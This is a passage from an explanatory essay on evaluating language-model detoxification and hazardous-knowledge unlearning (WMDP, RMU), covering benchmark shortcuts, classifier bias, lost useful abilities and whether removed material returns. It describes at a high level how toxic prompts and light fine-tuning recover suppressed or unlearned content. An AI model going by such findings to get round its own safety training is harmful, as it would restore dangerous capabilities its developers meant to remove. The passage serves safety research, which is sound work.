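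They did argue that a low score was more informative than a high one. A model with a high score might still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan, but one that scored low probably lacked the knowledge needed to help. The second claim matters most for unlearning, and it is reasonable for a model that nobody has altered. But an unlearning method changes a model specifically to lower its score, and it can do that without removing knowledge. Most crudely, a developer could make the model always choose A. If the correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters, it would score 25%, the same as a model with none of the knowledge.

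Li and colleagues ran two checks for this kind of failure, using CUT, the first version of the method that became RMU. One used 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the unlearning extended to more dangerous material. But the private questions had the same format and came from the same project, so a model that could no longer handle any multiple-choice question about viruses would do badly on both sets.

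For the other check, they trained a simple classifier to find the correct answers in the unlearned model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just using a crude trick like always choosing A, because its activations would then still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result doesn't rule out knowledge stored in a more complicated form. Testing whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back is a stricter check.

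### Can a multiple-choice score be wrong in both directions?

A multiple-choice test can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, because people who write tests often make the correct answer longer and more precise. Suppose the question is "Why do bakers let dough rest?" and the possible answers are "To cool the oven", "To remove salt", "To add colour" and "To let the gluten relax, so that the dough stretches without tearing". Someone who has never baked would probably choose the last one because it is the longest and most detailed.

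O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options, without the questions. One of them had a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three random guessers would all be right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

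They made a second test of 1,076 questions by removing 197 that make sense only when all the answers are visible, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. This version never shows the model the four answers together. Instead, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length and picks the most probable one.

The corrections made a large difference to the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' own models, both filtered and unfiltered:

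| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Shortcuts exaggerated how much hazardous knowledge remained, just as false positives exaggerated how much toxicity remained. The strongly filtered model scored 15 points above chance on the full test, which would suggest that it kept a fair amount of hazardous knowledge. But it scored only 10 points above chance on the robust questions, and the filtered models scored at about chance on the 1,076-question test.

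But the 405 questions test some knowledge of biology as well as test-taking skill. If only one of four statements about viruses is true, a model that knows virology can pick it out without seeing the question. Strong filtering lowered accuracy on these questions by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust ones, so the right answers must have depended partly on what the model had read about biology. O'Brien and colleagues probably removed some real tests of knowledge along with the shortcuts when they discarded the 405.

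They also considered whether the filtered model did badly because it was unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. After extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, screened for the relevant biology, both the weakly filtered and the unfiltered model gained about 2 points on the robust questions. The gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

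These results also cast doubt on 25% as the target for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models approximate retraining without the unwanted data, yet they scored about 40% on the full biology test. Some of the excess over 25% may be knowledge that slipped through the filter, but a model that knows little virology can still eliminate implausible answers. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%, well below what anyone could score by choosing the longest answer. Zephyr-7B differs from the filtered models in many ways, but a score that low may mean that RMU disrupted its ability to process biology questions as well as removing facts.

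Many researchers nevertheless assume that a lower score is always better. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and near-chance results as a success. By that standard, a method that makes a model incoherent about biology could outperform one that makes it answer like a model that had never studied the subject.

The opposite error is to conclude from a low score that the knowledge is gone. In an early example, the Harry Potter unlearning experiment, Eldan and Russinovich tested their model with a measure of how familiar it seemed with the books, and the unlearning held up well on that measure. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) then tested the same model with trivia questions, and the gap between it and the original model shrank. Other methods consistently extracted more knowledge of the books than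 a model without that knowledge should have had.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found a similar problem with WMDP. Multiple-choice accuracy often overstated the methods' success because it didn't measure the models' free-form answers. *K-Bench* (2026) extends this objection to the main unlearning benchmarks. Each measures only one output channel, such as the choice among four letters, so it can't detect information that a model no longer reveals there but still reveals elsewhere.

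These warnings had limited effect on practice, at least at first. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) surveyed that year's unlearning research and found that 31% of papers used WMDP or TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget 200 invented authors. Most papers that used such benchmarks cited them uncritically as measures of success.

More aggressive tests are not always more accurate. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach what it had lost. If a tester trains a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, the knowledge may have come from those papers. They conclude that existing evaluations can overstate or understate unlearning, and recommend that testers add as little information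 as possible.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. A developer who overestimates the remaining toxicity will probably filter too much, which makes the model worse, especially for the groups the classifier misjudges. If the developer instead overestimates how much hazardous knowledge is gone, they might release the model's parameters, which nobody can recall afterwards. Developers therefore need stronger supporting evidence for low WMDP scores than they did for low toxicity scores.

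### When the removal tool and the test share a source

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API to choose which documents to remove from the training data and to score the resulting model. They chose it for filtering because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. Gehman and colleagues had also used its scores to select clean text for fine-tuning and to evaluate the result.

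An error in the classifier then affects both the filtering and the scoring. If it mistakes friendly mentions of gay people for abuse, filtering removes those mentions, the model produces fewer of them and the score improves, although the model is no more polite. If it misses a certain kind of insult, that insult stays in the training data and goes unnoticed in the output. Welbl and colleagues saw this risk in their output filter, so they used a different classifier for that filter, trained on another set of rated comments. Their human raters provided a more independent check on all three interventions.

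WMDP has a similar overlap, because its biology forget set includes the papers that the question writers used as sources. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, but RMU used the literature behind them to determine what to disrupt. O'Brien and colleagues later extracted 6,178 blocklist terms from 15,231 papers in the same collection, filtered their pretraining data with the list and tested the resulting models on WMDP. They couldn't easily set aside questions from papers they hadn't used, because Li and colleagues had not disclosed which paper each question came from.

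The measured drop in accuracy still reflects a real loss of knowledge about the subjects in the test. But a dangerous subject that the specialists overlooked, or left out as too sensitive, could be missing from both the forget set and the questions. The filtered models might keep their knowledge of that subject without any effect on their scores.

The forget sets also overlap only loosely with the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget sets for long words from the correct answers and found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions therefore depends on knowledge from outside the forget set, particularly in cybersecurity. A method could remove exactly what the forget set contains and still leave the model scoring well above chance, so a method that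 lowers the score to chance may have removed much more than that.

The same problem recurred in unlearning, but there is no sign that WMDP's design descended from toxicity research, since Li and colleagues adopted the multiple-choice format from general tests of knowledge. Welbl and colleagues came close to predicting the problem in 2021, when they wrote that pushing automatic scores lower might not reduce toxicity as people judge it, and might only worsen the side effects. Their reasoning also applies to any other score that developers optimise after it has stopped tracking the harm.

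### Would a high score help someone in a laboratory?

Even a perfect multiple-choice test of WMDP's subject matter wouldn't show whether the knowledge helps anyone do harm. Making a biological weapon, for example, also requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Li and colleagues expected some of these obstacles to shrink as laboratory work became easier to automate or outsource, and noted that knowledge can sometimes get around them, but the test can't settle either argument.

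In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that measured practical help more directly. Novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for reconstructing a virus. Some used AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and completion rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

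This supports Li and colleagues' caution about high scores, since a model can answer many biology questions correctly without making a beginner competent in the lab. It is weaker evidence that AI help makes no difference, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and newer models might help more than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also didn't compare an original model with an unlearned one, so we can't tell from their trial how much real help disappears when a WMDP score falls from 64% to 31%.

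Toxicity scores were a much more direct measure of harm than hazardous-knowledge scores are. An insult can hurt or drive away the person who reads it, so a rater who reads the output sees something close to the harm itself. A correct answer about virology does harm only if someone combines it with other knowledge, materials and skill.

### Why researchers kept using cheap scores

Human rating is slow and expensive. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million continuations, so three ratings for each would require 7.5 million human judgments per model. Welbl and colleagues needed about 900 per setting. Reading abusive text is also unpleasant, so they trained raters on well-being, monitored how they were doing and let them opt out. They defended automatic scoring as a cheap first indication, and their results support that use, because the classifier ranked the models in much the same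 order as people did.

The case for WMDP is similar, since anyone can run it and compare methods on the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues defended multiple choice as standardised, scalable and suitable for models that can't yet hold a conversation. Researchers can't use a laboratory trial to evaluate dozens of versions of an unlearning method in an afternoon. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that researchers rely on proxies because they have no retrained model to compare with.

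A score that is quick to compute is most useful for deciding what to examine next. Li and colleagues suggested that a model scoring above some threshold on WMDP could go to biosecurity experts for closer testing. That rule is sensible for a model that has not undergone unlearning. But if developers have spent weeks driving the score down, the model could fall below the threshold and never reach the experts, so experts should test an unlearned model whatever its score.

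## What useful ability was lost with the harmful material?

Detoxification and hazardous-knowledge unlearning both damaged abilities that nobody meant to remove. Detoxified models became worse at predicting text written by or about minority groups, and models that had unlearned hazardous biology could no longer answer introductory virology questions. Overall scores often fell only slightly because most of the damage affected a small part of what the models could do.

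Removing harmful material can damage useful abilities for three reasons. First, a biased classifier may label harmless text as toxic, such as a friendly tweet in African-American English, so the model loses material it should have kept. Second, even an accurate classifier causes damage when harmful and harmless content appear in the same document. Deleting a forum thread because of one insult, for example, also deletes its forty posts about repairing a boiler. Third, harmful and harmless material can share features inside the model. A model probably processes papers on vaccines and papers on making viruses more transmissible with many of the same activations, so disrupting them could hurt its grasp of vaccines even if the forget set doesn't mention vaccines.

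Entanglement can mean that harmful and useful material share documents or that they share features inside the model. The remedy depends on the cause. A better classifier helps with mislabelled text, but it can't separate the insult from the boiler advice unless the developer also filters smaller pieces of text. If the two subjects share features inside the model, the developer needs an update that changes less of the model.

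### Detoxified models and minority voices

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. Three of them were fine-tuning the model on non-toxic text, steering it with PPLM, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. The fourth, GeDi, combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. All four methods relied on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

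The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English and their equivalents in White-Aligned English, the dialect associated with white Americans. This allowed them to vary the dialect while keeping the content much the same. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Detoxification sharply raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended, but also raised it on harmless ones. With PPLM, perplexity increased by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. These factors correspond to loss increases of about 0.74 and 1.46 per token, so the damage was roughly twice as large for text about minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets in African-American English.

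The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened detoxification with GeDi. This ratio exaggerates the difference a reader would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a model almost rules out a single word. If the probability of one token in a 20-token tweet falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, the tweet's perplexity rises by a factor of 2.5 even if the other 19 probabilities stay the same.

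Human judgments showed a similar but less dramatic pattern. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with the original GPT-2's. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic, and they rated every method except fine-tuning as less fluent. Quality was consistently worse for prompts in African-American English. The gap was largest for relevance, where annotators preferred GeDi only half as often for those prompts as for White-Aligned ones.

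The researchers blamed the training labels because annotators who don't know African-American English often misread it as toxic, and the classifier learns their bias. Another problem is that many toxic comments attack minorities. A comment that insults Muslims is correctly labeled toxic, but a classifier trained on many such comments can learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of abuse.

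This explanation is plausible, but the experiments establish the damage more firmly than its cause. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their models with ones trained on corrected labels. They also trained on comments but tested on tweets, and acknowledged that this mismatch accounts for some of the loss. If the comments contained little African-American English, training on them could have made a model worse at the dialect even with perfect labels.

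Whatever the cause, speakers of the dialect would have to change how they write to get good results from such a model. The model might also be unable to discuss some groups. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### What a strict data filter cost

Welbl and colleagues found similar damage when they retrained their model on filtered data. They compared the results with the unfiltered model and with an unfiltered model about a third its size:

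| Model | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | Loss on Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4 billion parameters | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

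The least toxic text scored below 0.1 on Perspective API, and the most toxic scored at least 0.5. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the answer depends on text much earlier in it.

The strictest filter left the model with about the same overall loss as the small model, but the filtered model did better on clean text and much worse on toxic text. It also scored seven percentage points lower than the small model on LAMBADA, which could not have been predicted from the overall loss.

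The filtered model's loss was 7% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size on the least toxic text, and 34% higher on the most toxic. Part of the 34% increase was intended, since a model that assigns abuse a low probability will rarely write it. However, some applications need a model that can recognize abuse. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the filtered model's activations, its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The drop is modest, but it affects moderation, which is what toxicity classifiers were built for.

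Most of this damage probably came from training without the kinds of text that the filter removed. When set at 0.1, the filter kept every document in the least toxic group, and loss on that group barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.32. When set at 0.05, it removed some of that group, and loss on the group rose to 2.47. The damage can't have come from disrupting shared internal features, because Welbl and colleagues trained each model from scratch rather than editing a finished one.

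A shortage of data is a less likely explanation. Every version trained for 300,000 steps on 256 sequences at a time, or about 77 million sequences. The strictest filter left 78 million documents, so training probably repeated few of them, and the researchers saw no signs of overfitting. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would have settled the question.

The strictest filter also removed far more than the text classified as toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored at least 0.5, but the filter discarded 78% of them. A document that scored 0.06 had an estimated 94% chance of being harmless. Welbl and colleagues noted that thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 are better for content moderators, and that Jigsaw had focused its bias reduction work on high scores. Their low thresholds therefore relied on scores for which the classifier was uncertain and possibly more biased.

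Filtering reduced the model's ability most on text about minority groups, introducing disparities that the original model didn't have. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among the ethnic categories, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised the loss most for that group.

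A biased classifier better explains the results for dialect. Perspective API gave 27.9% of tweets in African-American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of White-Aligned tweets. The dialect already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on it, compared with 4.77 on White-Aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. The results for women and Hispanic Americans are harder to attribute. The classifier may have misjudged harmless pages about them, or those pages may have contained more real abuse.

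Readers of samples from the filtered models would have noticed little of this. Human raters found 97–98% of the text comprehensible and grammatical for every combination of methods. Between 89% and 96% was consistent with the prompt, compared with 92% for the original model. PPLM's ratings are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed its most repetitive samples before the rating. The ratings also cover only what the models wrote, so they can't show whether the models had begun to avoid certain subjects.

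### How average loss can hide damage

An output filter can almost silence a subject without much effect on average loss. Suppose a program generates complete texts and accepts every one that its classifier considers harmless. It accepts a flagged text only with a small probability ε, and otherwise discards it and tries again. If the model originally gave a text *x* the probability p(*x*), the filtered system gives it

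p_filtered(*x*) = p(*x*) × c(*x*) / Z

where c(*x*) is 1 for unflagged text and ε for flagged text, and Z is the overall share of samples that the program accepts. Since Z can't be more than 1 and c(*x*) can't be less than ε, the filtered probability is at least ε × p(*x*). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

filtered loss ≤ original loss − (1/n) × ln ε

Suppose the program rejects 99% of flagged texts, so ε is 0.01, and each text has 100 tokens. The loss can then rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. For a model with a loss of 2.40, a rise that large would increase perplexity from 11.0 to about 11.5, yet flagged texts would become 100 times rarer relative to the others.

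The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. Welbl and colleagues imagine one that flags every text mentioning a female actor. The filtered system would almost never write about female actors, but its average loss would hardly change. The filter accepts or rejects each text as a whole, so the penalty is spread over all the text's tokens. Even if the filter accepted only one flagged text in 100 million, the per-token loss on a 100-token text would rise by no more than 0.18.

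This problem also arose in practice. When the researchers estimated the effect of picking the least toxic of four samples, the loss rose by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for each gender and ethnic group. The increases would be much the same if the filter were suppressing one of the groups. The researchers concluded that a large difference in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one is not evidence of fairness.

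### What RMU removed besides hazardous knowledge

Researchers who worked on hazardous knowledge usually checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) describes it as roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Li and colleagues also reported scores for individual subjects, which gave a very different picture of RMU's side effects. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning, and guessing would score 25%:

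| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
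| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

General accuracy fell by only one or two points. Li and colleagues described MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched" in a web summary of the project, which used RMU's predecessor CUT. But accuracy on virology fell to about chance in two of the three models, and accuracy on computer security fell by 20 to 38 points.

The average hides these losses because each subject contributes little to it. If all 57 subjects had the same number of questions, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower its overall score by only 0.8 points. Welbl and colleagues had given a similar warning about average loss, although the arithmetic was different.

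Zephyr lost a larger share of its virology knowledge than of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. It originally scored 27.4 points above chance on MMLU's virology questions, and RMU removed 97% of that margin, compared with 84% on WMDP's biology questions. Yi also lost a larger share of its virology knowledge, but Mixtral kept more of its own. MMLU's virology questions may be a poor measure, since GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on them, compared with 83.4% on MMLU overall. Even so, unlearning went badly wrong if a model could answer many of these questions beforehand and almost none afterwards.

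RMU was still much more selective than the other methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set, lowered general accuracy from 58.1% to 40.7% but left the model scoring 50.2% on hazardous biology. Yao's method lowered general accuracy to 44.7% and removed even less hazardous knowledge. Most of RMU's damage was confined to neighbouring subjects, where an average score is least likely to reveal it.

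Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the papers used to write the test questions, without a classifier, so classifier bias can't explain the loss of virology. A paper on a dangerous virus also explains how viruses enter cells and how laboratories grow them, and RMU disrupts the activations for every token in it. This harmless content is therefore one likely cause of the loss. Another is shared internal features, since a model may process most text about viruses in similar ways.

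For cybersecurity, the researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing" and "network sniffing". They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept those that scored at least 9. This more selective forget set may help explain why computer security scores fell less than virology scores in relative terms. Zephyr lost half its margin above chance in computer security. But the subjects also differ in how much their harmless and harmful parts overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive.

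The researchers also tested RMU on ordinary subjects. When they used it to remove international and professional law from Zephyr, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, and removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6% to 41.2%. So RMU damages neighbouring subjects even when the removed subject is harmless, and the extent of the damage depends on how closely the subjects are related.

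These experiments can't show whether mixed documents or shared features caused the loss, because the forget sets were passages from textbooks, which cover related topics together. One way to find out would be to run RMU on virology papers with their harmless background removed. If performance on introductory virology still collapsed, shared features would be the better explanation. The losses in college biology were small compared with those in virology, which suggests that any shared features are mostly limited to closely related topics.

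The same kind of damage clearly recurred in unlearning. The WMDP paper cites neither Xu nor Welbl and reports damage found with its own tests. Xu and colleagues had partly predicted the problem. They expected similar failures wherever developers controlled what a model generates, such as when steering its sentiment with data biased against some racial groups. But they didn't extend the warning to factual knowledge, and RMU's side effects didn't depend on biased labels.

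### What α can protect

RMU weights the retain loss by α, which determines how much the model's performance on retained text can worsen in exchange for more forgetting. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, so an update that raised the retain loss by 0.01 lowered the total loss only if it reduced the forget loss by more than 12.

The right value depends on the model, partly because activations vary in size. Li and colleagues used 350 for Yi and 1,600 for Mixtral. They also searched over which layer to change and how long to train, because a developer can't predict from the loss alone how many points of general accuracy a model will lose for a given reduction in hazardous knowledge.

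Detoxification had similar controls. Lowering the threshold of Welbl's data filter or raising GeDi's strength also reduced toxicity further, but with a greater loss of useful ability. In both detoxification and unlearning, adjusting these settings trades more removal for more damage. A more selective method would do less damage for the same amount of removal.

α also protects only what the retain loss measures. Li and colleagues used encyclopaedia text, so no value of α tells RMU directly to preserve virology. The protection did extend somewhat beyond that text. Yi's activations stayed about the same size as before on general biology papers, which weren't part of the training. But the researchers had used keywords to exclude biosecurity topics from those papers, so this check could not detect the damage to virology.

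Adding harmless virology to the retain set could help the model keep that knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that text too close to the forget set can teach the model the hazardous material again. The developer would also need to decide which virology is harmless. Atil's self-adjusting α helped on most models but failed on Llama, so tuning the balance remains difficult.

### Knowledge with two uses

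Removing harmful knowledge would also remove some useful ability, even with an accurate classifier, cleanly separated documents and a perfectly selective update. A fact that helps both a vaccine maker and an attacker can't be removed for only one of them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one of the main limits on unlearning as a safety measure.

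Barez and colleagues argue that if a developer removes only the dangerous details, a capable model may work them out again from harmless knowledge it still has. For example, a model that has lost one route for making a chemical might propose another that uses different materials. The developer could prevent this by removing more of the underlying chemistry, but students, pharmacists and safety officers need that chemistry too. Barez and colleagues add that because harmful and harmless knowledge are entangled, it is hard to predict which other abilities will suffer, and that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss.

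RMU's effect on virology supports the concern about side effects. It is weaker evidence that models can reconstruct what they have lost, because the WMDP questions mostly test knowledge that a model either recalls or doesn't. How much a model can reconstruct probably depends on the model, because one that can plan research needs fewer remaining facts than one that can only repeat what it has read.

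Li and colleagues thought dual-use knowledge was a bigger problem in some fields than in others. Defenders need most of what attackers know about cybersecurity. But the researchers thought some biology knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, was mainly offensive, and that a model could lose it with little harm to medicine. They therefore considered the biology questions the more promising guide for unlearning.

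Their own results seem to conflict with this view, because RMU damaged knowledge of introductory virology more than knowledge of computer security. But the two claims are compatible, since biologists may be able to distinguish clearly between offensive and defensive knowledge while RMU is too crude to remove only the offensive knowledge. In that case, a more selective method would help biology a great deal, but it would help cybersecurity less because the two kinds of knowledge are inherently harder to separate there.

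A company that runs the model on its own servers can reduce the loss of useful ability by giving approved specialists access to the original model. This does little for a nurse or a small firm's only system administrator, who may need ordinary virology or security advice but are unlikely to apply for special access. The company also has to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do.

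### Would better classifiers or more selective updates reduce the cost?

Welbl and colleagues argued that detoxification did not have to remove useful abilities, particularly if less biased classifiers became available. Xu and colleagues proposed better labelling procedures and training methods that work despite biased data. They also warned that better labels would cost more and that existing methods for correcting bias were far from perfect.

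Good indirect evidence supports this optimism. The strictest data filter discarded mostly text that its own classifier had classified as harmless, so a classifier that could separate abuse from other text would let a developer keep much more. Welbl and colleagues' results also show that combining milder methods could achieve nearly the same toxicity scores with much less loss of ability. With the mildest data filter and an output filter, the probability of toxicity was 0.02 on harmless prompts and 0.16 on toxic ones. Replacing the mildest data filter with the strictest lowered these figures to 0.01 and 0.08, but it also lowered the underlying model's LAMBADA accuracy from 48.5% to 34.9%.

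For many products, the milder combination would be the better choice. But much of its benefit came from the output filter, and the filter's bias can't be detected from average loss. A developer who adopted the combination would still need to check whether the system had stopped writing about certain groups or responding well to their dialects. Neither Welbl nor Xu tested a less biased classifier on the same model, so it is unknown how much one would help.

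More selective updates have also helped with toxicity in at least one case. Gao's changes to task-vector subtraction, mainly the extra training on non-toxic comments, avoided most of the rise in perplexity. This is some evidence that shared internal features were part of the problem in detoxification too, at least for methods that edit a finished model.

RMU improved on earlier methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge, but there is less evidence of further progress. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. On Zephyr, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%.

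That is slightly more forgetting than RMU achieved in cybersecurity, with a similar loss of general accuracy. But RMU's loss came from removing biology as well, so the comparison doesn't establish that the newer method is more selective. The MMLU average can't show which method is more selective either, because a 20-point loss in computer security would lower it by only about 0.35 points if the subjects were equal in size. Like PPLM, the newer method can't protect an open-weight model.

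To show convincingly that removal was selective, researchers would need separate scores for the subjects closest to the forget set, ideally based on questions that students, clinicians and security staff actually ask. Li and colleagues made a start by reporting separate scores for virology and computer security, and they released their unused biology and computing retain sets so that others could work on the problem.

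## Did the removed material come back?

Much of the removed material came back. Detoxified models that seldom wrote abuse by default wrote it far more often after a toxic prompt. A small amount of further training restored most of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

A method can keep material out of a model's answers by erasing it from the parameters or by bypassing it, which leaves it in the parameters but keeps the model from using it. The answers would look the same either way, but someone who examined the parameters could still find material that had only been bypassed.

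Researchers looked for bypassed material mainly by prompting and further training. Prompting changes only the input, so anything the model produces must come from its parameters or the prompt. Further training is more powerful but harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the material from scratch.

### How much toxicity did a toxic prompt bring out?

Welbl and colleagues gave their most strictly filtered model 25 attempts in each case. It produced toxic text at least once in 4% of cases without a prompt and in 41% of cases with a toxic prompt. Anyone who judged the model by its unprompted output would have badly underestimated how much toxic text it could still write.

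The toxic prompts didn't cancel the effect of the filter, though, because they made the unfiltered model much worse too. To make the high rates easier to compare, the table also estimates the chance for a single continuation, assuming that every continuation has the same chance:

| Model | Toxic at least once, no prompt | Toxic at least once, toxic prompt | Chance per continuation, no prompt | Chance per continuation, toxic prompt |
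|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 16% | 87% | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Strictest data filter | 4% | 41% | 0.16% | 2.1% |
| Unfiltered, steered with PPLM | 5% | 76% | 0.2% | 5.5% |

On this estimate, the filter made toxic continuations about four times rarer, with or without a toxic prompt. PPLM made them more than three times rarer without a prompt, but only 1.4 times rarer with a toxic one. These factors are rough because real prompts vary a great deal, but the raw percentages show the same pattern. The filtered and steered models were almost equally mild without a prompt, but the steered model was more toxic when given toxic prompts.

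One would expect this if the filter had kept much of the abuse out of the parameters while PPLM only suppressed it. But PPLM also limits how strongly it steers the model, to keep the text fluent, and stronger steering might have worked better on toxic prompts. The 41% also may not consist entirely of stored abuse, because a toxic prompt supplies insults and a tone that a model good at continuing text will tend to match. The classifier probably also flagged some text wrongly, since it was less reliable on heavily detoxified output.

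These tests varied only the prompt, so they didn't measure how quickly retraining could make a detoxified model abusive again. Gehman and colleagues showed how easily training on toxic documents makes GPT-2 more toxic, but they started from the original model, so they didn't test how well a detoxified one would resist.

### What did preference training leave inside GPT-2?

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, before and after detoxification. Each layer reads the current activations and adds to them, and the activations after the last layer determine the next-token probabilities.

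Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, which contains 4,096 pairs of vectors in this model. The key vector in a pair determines when the pair becomes active, and the value vector determines what it then adds. In symbols,

output = Σ f(**x** · **k**_i) **v**_i

where **x** is the incoming activation, **k**_i and **v**_i are the key and value vectors of pair *i*, and f is a function that turns negative numbers into values close to zero. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value vector the block adds. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely.

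To find the value vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final activations. The classifier was 94% accurate and gave them a direction associated with toxicity. They then searched for value vectors pointing the same way. Some of these promoted swearwords, and others promoted words like "arrogant" and "hypocritical".

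To check that the vectors affected what the model wrote, the researchers subtracted one of them from the last layer's activations during generation. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then detoxified the model with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a widely used way to train models on people's preferences. DPO learns from pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences, using PPLM to write the toxic halves. The loss for one pair is

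loss = −ln s(β ln P − β ln N)

where P is the new model's probability of the harmless continuation divided by the original model's, N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number β affects how far the model may drift from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the harmless continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

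This loss depends only on how probable each continuation is, so any internal change that makes toxic text less likely will reduce the loss, even if the model can still write such text.

DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic value vectors barely changed, and the cosine similarity between the old and new parameters stayed above 0.99 throughout the model. But the toxic vectors became active less often, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic keys less well.

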